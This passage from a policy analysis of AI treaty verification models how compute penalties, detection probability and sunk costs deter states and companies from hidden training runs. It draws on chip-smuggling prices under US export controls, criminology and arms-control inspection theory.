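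These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, not estimated from evidence. The model also assumes that findings are always true and public, although real monitors produce false alarms and keep some findings secret. Finally, it treats a temporary lead as decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that overtook the paused leader would still reach the final capability level second, because the leader would restart on schedule and retake the lead. If only the first to reach that level gained a lasting advantage, cheating would be worth much less to the follower.

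### What a penalty does to the window

A compute penalty lengthens the response window, since a secret programme with less useful computing takes longer to catch up. The effect is easiest to calculate for two countries with equal compute, where the follower is six months behind and relies on its own research. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research. If hiding the programme divides its useful compute by k, Gan's formula for the catch-up time at the start of the pause becomes

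w = 12 × log₂(1 + 0.293√k) months

The table combines this with the highest monitoring rate the two countries would accept, 0.056 findings a month. All other inputs stay as Gan set them, including a fixed 12-month window for the leader's own violations.

| Compute penalty k | Response window at the start (months) | Detection probability within the window | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
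| 1 | 4.4 | 22% | cannot start |
| 2 | 6.0 | 28% | cannot start |
| 5 | 8.7 | 38% | month 5 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 47% | month 11 |

In this example, a twofold penalty leaves the detection probability below the 32% needed for deterrence, while a fivefold penalty raises it above that level. The penalty works entirely by giving inspectors more time, and the extra cost of the run plays no part. The effect would be larger if the additional sites also raised the rate of findings, and smaller if the follower could copy the leader's published research, because a compute penalty does not slow copying.

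### Certainty and severity of punishment

The idea that detection deters more than punishment comes from research on crime. In Becker's 1968 economic model, an offender who cares only about the average result multiplies the probability of punishment by its size, so doubling either has the same effect. Criminologists have since studied whether real offenders behave this way.

In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews the evidence and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. In Florida, offenders face much harsher sentences from the age of 18, but a careful study of individual records found no clear drop in offending at that age. California's "three strikes" law threatened some people with 25 years or more in prison, and arrests in that group fell by about 20%, a modest effect for so large a threat. By contrast, an experiment with people who owed court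 fines found that the near-certain prospect of a short jail term made many more of them pay.

*Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of Nagin's influential 2013 review of the field, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks certainty first, speed second and severity third. Nagin says the certainty of being caught deters people only if something unpleasant follows, though it need not be extreme.

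These findings may not apply well to governments. Nagin argues that certainty deters partly because people who are arrested face shame and lose friends, jobs and reputation, whatever the court decides. The managers of a company caught in a secret training run would face much the same losses, but officials who ran one on their government's orders might be honored for it. The crime studies also include many young people who act on impulse, while a state would plan a hidden run for years and could study the likely punishment in detail. Severity may therefore matter more to a state than to the offenders in these studies.

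A better reason to expect certainty to matter to states follows from the decision rule. Timely discovery of a hidden run takes away the model's strategic value as well as bringing the loss L, whereas a burglar caught a month later has usually had some use of the money. Raising q therefore makes the state both less likely to gain V and more likely to lose L. For the invented state, with V = 200 and L = 100, raising q by a tenth, from 40% to 44%, lowers the expected value of cheating by 12, while raising L by a tenth lowers it by only 4.

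Inspection theory, a branch of game theory, fits governments more closely than criminology does. Gan cites 1996 work by Avenhaus and Canty in this tradition, which treats verification as a contest between an inspector and a party that may cheat, each planning around what the other is likely to do. Its models are used to work out how often to inspect, how quickly inspectors must reach a finding, and when compliance becomes the better choice. They require no assumptions about shame or impulse, but they do require values for the payoffs, which nobody has measured for AI.

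### Whether cost and detection are separate levers

One could object that this argument attributes to the compute penalty a deterrent effect that comes from monitoring. Governments can raise q directly by paying informants and launching satellites, and they can raise costs by restricting chip sales. On this view, they should choose whichever is cheaper and stop asking how large k is.

An evader's costs can rise without increasing its risk of detection. If it pays twice the market price for the same chips, it has no additional sites to hide. An evader may also accept a slow method because it is hard to detect, as the underwater data centre would be once it was running.

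In the site-month formula, exposure depends on the monthly risk of discovery at each site (h) multiplied by the compute penalty (k). A method with a fivefold penalty therefore makes the evader safer only if it cuts h to less than a fifth of its original level. Some disguises fall well short of that, including most of those tested in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, which slowed training without reliably hiding it. An evader that used them in a monitored data centre would train more slowly and so be exposed to detection for longer.

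A rule that forces an evader to spread out, hire more people or take more time therefore raises both the cost of evasion and the chance of detection. Such a rule deters states more than one that only makes chips expensive. The memory limit is a good example because it mainly increases the number of sites an evader needs. The distinction matters less for companies, since cost and the risk of detection both deter them strongly.

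### Monitoring that exposes military secrets

The strongest reason to doubt that detection can be the main deterrent is that states may refuse the monitoring it requires. Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring under an arms control deal must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. If any monitoring thorough enough to deter cheating would also reveal too much, no deal is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

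Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They attribute this to fear that the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured other governments, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general arms limits without inspections. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without a government's consent.

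Gan's model counts only resources in the cost of monitoring, so it leaves out the danger of what inspectors might learn. A government that also feared this would accept less monitoring, and the agreement would end before month 18.9 or never start.

How serious the problem would be for AI depends on where the chips are. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to do least harm at civilian sites with few other secrets, and most harm at military sites in closed states. Inspectors might learn trade secrets at a commercial data centre, but they might learn about cyberweapons or war plans at a defence ministry's computing centre. A state that wanted to hide a training run would have good reason to put it there. Baker and colleagues propose equipment that would check how chips were used without showing inspectors the models or data. Much of this equipment does not exist yet, and the rest still needs testing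 against determined attempts to defeat it.

A compute penalty may ease this conflict. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state needs less monitoring if cheating is more expensive or takes longer to succeed, and a penalty makes cheating both slower and more expensive. A larger hidden programme is also easier to detect from outside the country, through satellite images and espionage. At k = 5, two governments might accept inspections they would consider too weak at k = 1, and those inspections would expose fewer of their secrets.

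## What buyers have paid for chips under export controls

Each of the four views makes assumptions about how much extra a company or government would pay for computing. American export controls provide some real prices to compare with those assumptions. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers have had to buy smuggled chips, rent chips abroad or use weaker domestic ones.

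These prices show what buyers will pay for scarce compute, but they are only indirect evidence of what anyone would pay for secrecy. A Chinese company that trains on smuggled chips has no need to hide the training from its own government, and Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. The people who get the chips out of other countries bear most of the legal risk. Some buyers do have a reason to be discreet, though. Many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear American sanctions, according to an April 2026 Reuters report carried in The Standard as *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*.

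### How many chips smugglers delivered

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 allege went missing or left for China, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of these. US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips, and reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Epoch AI lowered the total to allow for false allegations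 and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI based its second count on the Chinese market. It multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added purchases that bypass dealers. The median estimate was 700,000 chips. Epoch AI combined the simulated results from both counts to get its final range.

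The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of it, but allowed for a range of 10% to 80%. Other evidence suggests that the trade is large. The American think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it considers the data unreliable. Epoch AI also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

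The makers' prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases were about $17,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the median estimated stock would have cost about $11 billion if sold legally. Epoch AI estimates that chips resell for roughly 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, so Chinese buyers may have paid between $5 billion and $11 billion extra. Companies will pay a moderate premium for large amounts of compute when they cannot get enough legally.

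### Prices from 2024 to December 2026

Early on, buyers often paid no premium. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cites a 2024 Financial Times finding that banned Nvidia chips cost less to access in China than in the United States. In two smuggling deals in Epoch AI's records, the resale prices were 1.3 and 2.1 times the maker's price.

Prices have since risen sharply. The clearest price series is for a server with eight B300 chips, which are among Nvidia's most advanced. The table shows each Chinese price divided by a US price of $500,000 for late 2025 and $550,000 after that.

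| Date | Price in China | Multiple of the US price | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | 1.1 | Industry sources |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan | 1.8 | Industry sources |
| June 2026 | $1.1 million | 2.0 | Chip traders |
| September 2026 | 10.3 million yuan | 2.8 | Purchase contract |
| October 2026 | 17 million yuan | 4.6 | Asking price |
| November 2026 | $2.8 million | 5.1 | Reported black-market price |
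| December 2026 | $3 million | 5.5 | Asking price, no stock |

The first two prices come from the Reuters report. The June price is from the Financial Times, via Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (2026). Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, compares the June price with a US price of about $400,000, which would raise the multiple to 2.8. The September and October prices are from *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the business magazine 财经杂志 (Caijing), which also gives the US price as about $550,000. The November price is from Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) and is for a B300 "rack", assumed in the table to be the same eight-chip server.

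The September contract is the best evidence that a buyer would pay well above twice the US price. Its price includes 13% Chinese sales tax, and excluding that lowers the multiple to about 2.5. The signed contract doesn't prove that the buyer got the server or paid in full. Caijing reports that sellers often break such contracts when prices rise. If the price passed 13 million yuan, a seller who had agreed to 7 million could pay a 30% penalty and still earn almost 4 million more by selling to someone else. One broker the magazine followed spent two months looking for B300s and buyers without completing a deal.

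The last prices in the table are weaker evidence. The $3 million reported in 方 (2026), *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, is an asking price, so it does not show what any developer has paid. The article, which relays the South China Morning Post, also says that resellers in Shenzhen have run out of B300s and that buyers who need a server at once have to take older models.

Some companies stopped buying long before prices reached that level. In April, when servers cost 1.8 times the US price, Reuters' sources said that some companies had found them too expensive and were looking into renting instead. This supports the view that added cost deters companies, although these companies still wanted compute and were changing how they got it.

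### The smaller premium on rented chips

Rents show what developers will pay for an hour of computing better than server prices do, because a server's owner can resell it. A company that bought a B300 server for 7 million yuan in April could have asked 17 million for it in October. An evader cannot resell the chip-hours that a hidden run wastes.

In April, rents on one-year contracts in China reached 190,000 yuan a month. If that is the rent for one eight-chip server, it comes to about $4.65 per chip-hour. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) cites an index of B300 rents that rose steadily from $4.55 an hour in November 2025 to $7.72 by the end of October 2026. The Chinese rent in April was therefore probably no higher than the US rent at the time, although the server cost 1.8 times as much in China. At that rent, an owner would have needed three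 years to recover the price of the server, before paying for electricity.

By June, rents in China matched or exceeded US rents, according to the Financial Times survey reported by Tom's Hardware. Chinese B300 rents then rose by almost 10% in the second half of November, while the US index fell 7% in about a month. If the two were equal before these changes, Chinese developers would now pay about 1.2 times the US rent. Much of the recent rise in server prices may therefore reflect dealers' bets that prices will keep rising, rather than what computing is worth to developers. These rents are quotes from a small market, so they don't show how much computing a large customer could get at that price.

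### Renting abroad and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries' data centres. This was generally legal, and it gave them the most advanced hardware without a smuggler's markup.

That route is now closing. Downing reported in early November that Nvidia had told overseas partners to keep at least 51% of their rental business non-Chinese. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced a wider rule, which took effect three days later. According to Stan, the rule covers data centres in five countries (Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) that do a significant share of their computing for Chinese companies. Operators that don't obtain a US licence within 90 days can no longer buy advanced American chips. The Malaysian government has told 117 approved projects to comply.

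Within about a week, sellers were offering thousands of B300s meant for such data centres, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). Operators in Asia also tried to rent their spare capacity to American customers. Meanwhile, dealers in Shenzhen quoted prices more than $2 million above the US price of a server. A gap that large would close quickly if owners could safely sell to China. Its persistence suggests that owners fear prosecution or cannot get the chips across the border, so the high multiples reflect how hard the chips are to supply as well as how much buyers want them.

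Citing unnamed sources, the Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas chips entirely. If the pace of Moonshot's work is proportional to its compute, this is similar to a compute penalty of k = 2.

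Moonshot evidently expects to carry on under those conditions, which suggests that a twofold slowdown need not stop a company with no faster legal option. But Moonshot has not chosen the delay in return for anything, and a company that wants looser rules has a reason to stress the harm the current rules do. Moonshot's American competitors would also keep their normal pace, so it could still lose customers to them.

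### Beijing's push for domestic chips

In 2025 the Chinese government began pushing companies away from the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed and towards domestic chips that do less work for the same electricity. It urged companies to avoid the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier export rules. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed.

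Chinese companies resisted their government's pressure to avoid Nvidia chips. BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy* (2025) relays a September 2025 Reuters report that demand for Nvidia's products remained strong. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had complained to regulators about the electricity bills from using domestic chips, which needed 30% to 50% more power than Nvidia's H20 for the same AI output. Several provinces responded with subsidies that cut power bills by up to half for large data centres using domestic chips, and excluded those using foreign ones.

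At the maximum subsidy, a data centre that needed 1.5 times as much power would pay half the price per unit, so its electricity bill would be 25% lower than with the H20. The companies resisted a penalty of 1.3 to 1.5 times on electricity, which was only one part of their costs, and local governments offered subsidies that could more than cover it. This is the clearest case in the chip trade of a state accepting an efficiency loss that companies did not want to bear.

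However, the H20 is a low standard for comparison. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated in 2025 that Huawei's largest AI system used more than twice as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's best comparable system. The firm based this on hardware specifications rather than tests on real training runs.

Training on domestic chips has also caused problems that a power subsidy cannot solve. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model. Huawei's own researchers did better, reporting in May 2025 that they had trained a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% of the chips' peak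 speed. Compared with the 40% assumed earlier for an H100, that is a penalty of about 1.3, in addition to the lower peak speed of each chip. The penalty could be much larger for a team without the chip's designers, and k has no finite value for a run that fails.

Beijing accepted a further loss when Washington approved sales of the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, in December 2025. Chinese customs officers were told to block it, according to Tom's Hardware, and months later the US commerce secretary said that Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese companies. The Reuters report from April attributes the lack of sales to both governments, which had approved exports but disagreed about the conditions. Domestic production could not fill the gap, because Huawei produces only a small share of the computing power that Nvidia does. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts that share for 2026 at about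 the same level as Epoch AI did, even on the generous assumption that Huawei makes two million AI chips that year.

The Chinese government seems to have accepted less computing power for the sake of independence, while still considering what its leading companies were losing. Liu reported in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia H200 Chips* that Beijing planned to approve small purchases by some of the biggest AI companies to ease a shortage. By September 2026, Nvidia had sent some AI chips to China under tightly controlled terms, according to Fadilpasic (2026) in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*.

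State bodies did not always follow the policy. TechCentral's *China acquires Nvidia chips despite US ban* (2024) describes tender documents showing that military bodies and state research institutes had bought small batches of banned Nvidia chips. More recently, Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported banned chips at one of the country's largest state companies. The tenders show that officials who needed results sometimes preferred the better chip to the domestic one. They are not evidence that the state paid for secrecy, because reporters were able to find them.

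### Industrial policy, shortage and weak enforcement

China's support for domestic chips may be an investment rather than a sign that its government ignores waste. Each Ascend chip that a data centre uses brings Huawei revenue and experience, and gives programmers a reason to improve its software. The government can hope that the penalty will shrink and that the country will gain a chip industry. The chip-hours wasted in a hidden training run would bring none of these benefits. A state that accepts using 1.5 times the power to build a chip industry might refuse the same penalty if it gained only secrecy.

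The investment also has a security motive, which is closer to the motives for a secret programme. A country that depends on Nvidia can lose its supply whenever Washington changes the rules, as the November 2026 rule showed. The policy is therefore moderate evidence that the Chinese government will pay for strategic independence, but it does not show the most the government would pay.

A shortage that extended well beyond China explains part of the premium the companies paid. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes rental capacity for every type of AI chip as sold out in early 2026. By late November, new B300 orders took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. An American buyer who wanted a server immediately might also have had to pay more than $550,000, in which case the table overstates the Chinese premium. A developer with customers waiting may also pay three times the normal price for a few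 servers that bring in revenue immediately, but refuse to pay it for the thousands needed for a large training run.

Companies have also changed their plans now that foreign chips are hard to get at any price. According to 方, Reuters reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to domestic chips. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* adds that some large companies were scrambling for Huawei chips after a new AI model suggested that the chips could perform very well. Foreign chips had become harder to get and domestic chips may have improved, so these changes don't show that the companies had stopped caring about efficiency.

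Weak enforcement probably explains the volume of smuggling better than a high willingness to pay does. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents ends in December 2025, when a B300 server in China still cost only about 1.1 times the US price, so most of those chips were smuggled while premiums were low. Prices rose steeply after March 2026, when US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro and authorities in Taiwan and Malaysia opened their own investigations. There is no comparable estimate of how many chips buyers have bought at the prices of late 2026, which were five times the normal level.

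Enforcement can raise costs a great deal. In about a year, chip prices in China rose from slightly above US prices to more than five times US prices, mostly because sellers faced more risk. A treaty that tracked chips could raise prices by similar multiples without slowing anyone's training.

### How the price multiples compare with a compute penalty

A price premium raises only the cost of the hardware, while a compute penalty also multiplies the electricity, the floor space and either the time or the number of chips. If servers make up a share h of the cost of computing and their price rises by a factor of m, the total cost rises by a factor of

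1 + h(m − 1)

If hardware makes up 60% of the total cost (h = 60%, an assumed figure), April's price of 1.8 times the US price multiplies the total cost by about 1.5. September's contract, at 2.8 times the US price, multiplies it by about 2.1, and the highest asking price, at 5.5 times, multiplies it by 3.7. Smuggled servers also come without Nvidia's support or repairs, which adds an unknown amount to their cost.

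There is good evidence that companies have paid up to about 1.5 times the normal total cost, and evidence from a single contract that one paid about twice. The only higher figures are asking prices, and these still imply less than a fivefold compute penalty. The Chinese government's measured losses are a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, or somewhat above two based on specifications, and it publicly accepted them to build an industry. No price in the chip trade comes near a tenfold penalty, which would mean a server costing 16 times as much in Shenzhen as in the United States.

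## How money already spent changes the decision

Chip buyers decide what to pay before they own the hardware, but an evader that already owns its chips cannot recover the purchase price by complying. This sunk cost can weaken a compute penalty in two ways. First, an owner loses little by wasting chips that have no better use, and data on AI training support this. Second, people sometimes continue a project because they have spent so much on it, even when stopping would leave them better off. The evidence for this second effect comes from studies of subjects other than AI training, and their results conflict.

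### What a penalty costs an owner

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The hardware cost about $800 million to buy, but the final training run used up only about $40 million in hardware value and electricity, because the chips were still useful afterwards. Electricity averaged 9% of such costs across the models in the study, which would make it about $3.6 million for GPT-4. These prices are old and the run was small by today's standards, but they show that a training run requires much less new spending from a developer that already owns the chips.

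At k = 5, an evader needs the chip-hours of five such runs. The table shows what the extra four would cost in three situations.

| Evader's situation | Extra cost of a fivefold penalty |
|---|---|
| Buys four more clusters and cannot resell them | about $3.2 billion |
| Owns enough chips, but could rent them out | about $320 million |
| Owns enough chips, which would otherwise stand idle | about $14 million |

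The middle row uses the study's finding that cost estimates based on cloud rental prices were, on average, about twice those for owned hardware. Renting out the chip time for one run could therefore earn about $80 million. The last row counts only electricity. If the owner used only one cluster, a three-month run would take an extra year, and 50 engineers at $330,000 each (the study's median for pay and benefits) would add $16.5 million. Even with that added, the penalty would cost this owner about a hundredth of what it costs the buyer in the first row.

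The cost of wear on chips is harder to estimate. Cottier and colleagues left hardware failures out of their calculation because chips lose value much faster when better ones are released than they do by failing. Wear would matter more if an agreement stopped the development of better chips.

The gap between idle and busy chips is even wider at October's US rent of $7.72 an hour for a B300 chip. If the chip and its cooling draw 2 kilowatts at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour (both assumed figures), an hour's electricity costs 16 cents. An owner without customers loses only that electricity when an hour of chip time is wasted, while an owner with customers loses the rent, which is nearly 50 times as much.

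Money already spent on chips can make a company much harder to deter. With no risk of discovery, the hypothetical company in the first section would accept at most a threefold penalty if it had to pay the full cost of its computing. If it already owned enough idle chips and paid only for electricity, which is 9% of the full cost, it would accept up to a 33-fold penalty.

### Idle chips and chips that can earn

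The strength of a penalty therefore depends partly on what an agreement lets owners do with their chips. If it bans large training runs but lets companies serve customers with existing models, chip time still has a price, and a hidden run at k = 5 uses five hours of it for every hour an open run would need. If the agreement shuts down most AI work, that price could fall close to zero, and the companies with the most chips would then have the least to lose by wasting them.

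Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, declared data centres keep running and growing, so chip time should keep its value as long as customers want it. One reader proposed a variant that slows AI by restricting the supply of chips instead. If owners could still use the chips they had, this might even raise the value of chip time, because fewer chips would serve the same customers.

Permitted work has much less effect on chips that are already hidden. The owner gave up the rent on those chips when it hid them, because renting them out openly would attract attention. They are therefore idle in this sense even when every declared chip is busy. So permitted work does more to discourage an owner from hiding chips in the first place, or from misusing chips in a monitored data centre, than to deter an owner that already has a secret stockpile from using it. The waste still matters to a state with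 few hidden chips, since it could have used the same chips to test new ideas or run a finished model.

### Experiments on throwing good money after bad

Experiments in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) suggest that most people find it difficult to ignore money already spent. As an exception, the paper recounts that Thomas Edison raised the output of an underused lamp factory by 25% while adding only 2% to its costs, then sold the extra lamps in Europe below their average cost of production.

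In one experiment, students imagined running an airline that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a competitor began selling a better and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the budget to finish. Of 60 others told that the project had not started and would cost $1 million, only 10 would have funded it. Some in the first group may have liked the idea of finishing something, so the result does not isolate the effect of the money already spent.

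A field experiment avoids that problem. Arkes and Blumer sold season tickets at a university theatre and gave randomly chosen buyers a discount. People who paid the full $15 used an average of 4.1 tickets in the first half of the season, compared with 3.3 for those who paid $13 or $8. In the second half, the groups did not differ significantly. An effect that fades within a year would matter little to a weapons programme or a hidden run lasting several years, but a $15 purchase is weak evidence of how long the effect lasts after someone spends billions.

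An earlier experiment by Barry Staw, published in 1976, tested whether people persist in order to justify their own choices. Participants played an executive who had to fund one of two product lines. Half made the first choice themselves, and half read that someone else had made it. They then learned whether the chosen line had succeeded or failed, and divided another $20 million between the two lines. Those who had personally chosen a failing line gave it the most money.

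Attempts to replicate Staw's finding have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's problem to 365 people, about 50% more than in the original. Participants put more money into successful products, and it made no difference who had made the first choice. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw.

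*Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022) found that people who had invested more real money were less likely to continue. When the investments were imaginary, it found the usual sunk-cost effect, in which people who have invested more are more likely to continue. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021), however, found that people did react differently to bad news when they had lost money and had made the original investment themselves. A treaty drafter should not assume that an evader will persist just because it has spent a lot. Neither study involved AI, secrecy or a government's decision.

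### How companies behave

Better evidence about organisations comes from company mergers. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) studied deals in which the buyer paid with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rose between signing and completion, the buyer paid more for the same business. This extra cost had nothing to do with the quality of the business, so it should not have affected whether the buyer later sold it. Yet an increase in this cost from the 25th to the 75th percentile reduced later sales of acquired businesses by 8% to 9%. The effect was strongest while the chief executive who had made the deal was still in office.

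Companies therefore respond only slightly to sunk costs, and they can write off very large ones. General Motors bought the self-driving car company Cruise in 2016 and spent more than $10 billion on its robotaxi business. In December 2024 it stopped funding that business, expecting to save more than $1 billion a year. The same chief executive was in charge for both the purchase and the exit, so a company does not always need new leadership to abandon a failing project.

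But investors can demand a write-off only if they know about the project. At Barings, a British bank, the trader Nick Leeson hid losses in a secret account and made ever larger bets to recover them. By February 1995 the losses had reached £827 million, and the bank collapsed. A company that hides a training run from regulators may also hide it from most of its shareholders, which would remove one of the main pressures to stop. It is also unclear how well such pressure works. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed replication of a study on how accountability affects people's commitment to losing projects.

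A company close to bankruptcy may gamble for a different, rational reason. Its shareholders will lose almost everything if it complies, and the law usually protects them from losing more than they invested. Suppose complying is worth nothing to the invented company instead of $3 billion, and discovery would cost its owners $1 billion instead of $10 billion. At k = 1, deterring it would then take a detection probability of 71%, up from 12.5%. Few lenders would finance the run, but a failing AI company might already own the chips it needs.

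### How governments behave

In 1981, when Congress reviewed funding for the Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project in the American South, the government had already spent $1.1 billion on it. Arkes and Blumer quote senators from Alabama and Tennessee who argued that stopping would waste that money. Construction also brought jobs to both states, so the sunk cost may have been a convenient argument rather than the senators' real motive. Congress kept funding the canal, which opened in 1985 to much less traffic than its supporters had forecast. But in 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, even though the government had already spent about $2 billion on it.

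A closer parallel to a hidden training run is the CIA's secret interrogation programme after the attacks of September 2001. *Wronging past rights* (Meyers, Białek and colleagues, 2019) cites a Senate report that put the programme's cost at well over $300 million, not counting staff. Within three months of the first interrogations, reports suggested that the methods did not prevent attacks, but the programme continued for years. The paper suggests that sunk costs often explain such persistence. There are other explanations in this case: the CIA maintained that the programme produced useful intelligence, few outsiders knew enough to challenge it, and officials who admitted failure would also have been admitting to a possible crime.

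Barack Obama banned the methods two days after becoming president in 2009. A new leader has less reason to defend an old decision. F. W. de Klerk ended South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme after taking office in 1989, although it had already built six bombs. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, a study of a working organisation by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, gives conditional support to the idea that a change of decision-maker helps. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists a later test as mixed.

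Leaders who stay in office may have good personal reasons to persist with a failing project. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) found, in experiments with 3,888 people, that others trusted decision-makers more if they stuck with a failing course of action. This applies to chief executives as well as ministers, but a company's losses eventually appear in its accounts or exhaust its cash, while a government can keep funding a failing classified project. In a state whose leaders stay in power for decades, there may be no new leader with a reason to cancel it.

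### Why an early penalty deters more than a late one

If a government knows about a fivefold penalty before it buys any chips, it must plan for five times the hardware. For a run like GPT-4's, that raises the purchase from $800 million to $4 billion. If the penalty arrives after the government has bought and hidden one cluster, the same training takes longer but adds only about $14 million in electricity, plus staff costs. This is an inference from the training-cost data and the decision rule, since nobody has observed an evader making the choice.

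A penalty that takes effect after an evader has hidden its chips still limits what it can build with them. It can also force new spending. Under Rahman's proposed memory limit, an evader that had prepared 34 sites for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 170. It might still be able to use its old chips, but it would have to pay for the extra sites and risk someone noticing them.

Announcing a penalty early gives owners time to hide chips. The AI Futures Project's estimate of hidden Chinese compute assumes that the hiding begins a year before the agreement. Governments could reduce this problem by tracking new chips before they announce limits on training.

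Beijing's 2025 order against foreign chips in state-funded data centres fits the argument about timing. The government wrote off some past spending by making projects less than 30% complete remove foreign chips they had already installed, but this strictest rule applied to the projects that had spent the least. That may have been a sensible way to avoid the cost of rebuilding nearly finished data centres, rather than a sign that the government was reluctant to accept losses.

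The invented company would gain $3 billion from a hidden model compared with complying, so it would not start a run that cost $5 billion at k = 5. But if it had underestimated the penalty and already spent half the money, finishing would cost only another $2.5 billion. That is less than the $3 billion gain, so it would be rational to continue if there were no risk of discovery.

Possible punishment for past violations adds to this problem. For the invented state, complying was worth 50 and discovery cost 100, so a detection probability of about 50% was enough to deter it from starting. Suppose it has started, and there is a 30% chance that others will discover and punish the violation even if it stops now. Stopping is then worth only 20, and the probability of detection if it continues must be about 60% to make it stop. If punishment for the past were certain, that probability would have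 to be about 83%. The exact figures depend on the invented payoffs, but in general a government gains less by stopping the more it expects to suffer for what it has already done.

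## Whether being caught deters a government

Monitoring deters an evader only if someone is able and willing to act on what it finds. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will probably not deter a violator who expects to gain more than it will lose from the response. His 1961 article "After Detection: What?" made the argument famous. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, quotes the article's warning that a nation will cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

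The decision rule used so far leaves this problem out, because it assumes that others answer every violation they discover in time. Let a be the chance that they do. A state that others catch but do not punish keeps its model, so it hides the run if

(1 − qa)V − qaL − kC > U

The table gives the detection probability, q, needed to deter the invented company and the invented state from the first section.

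| Chance of a response once caught (a) | Company, k = 1 | State, k = 1 | State, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5% | 50% | 47% |
| 75% | 17% | 66% | 62% |
| 50% | 25% | 99% | 93% |
| 25% | 50% | no probability is enough | no probability is enough |

If there is at most an even chance that being caught will bring a response, the state complies only when detection is almost certain. If the chance is much lower, even perfect monitoring does not deter the state. Weak enforcement matters less for the company because it has less to gain relative to what it could lose.

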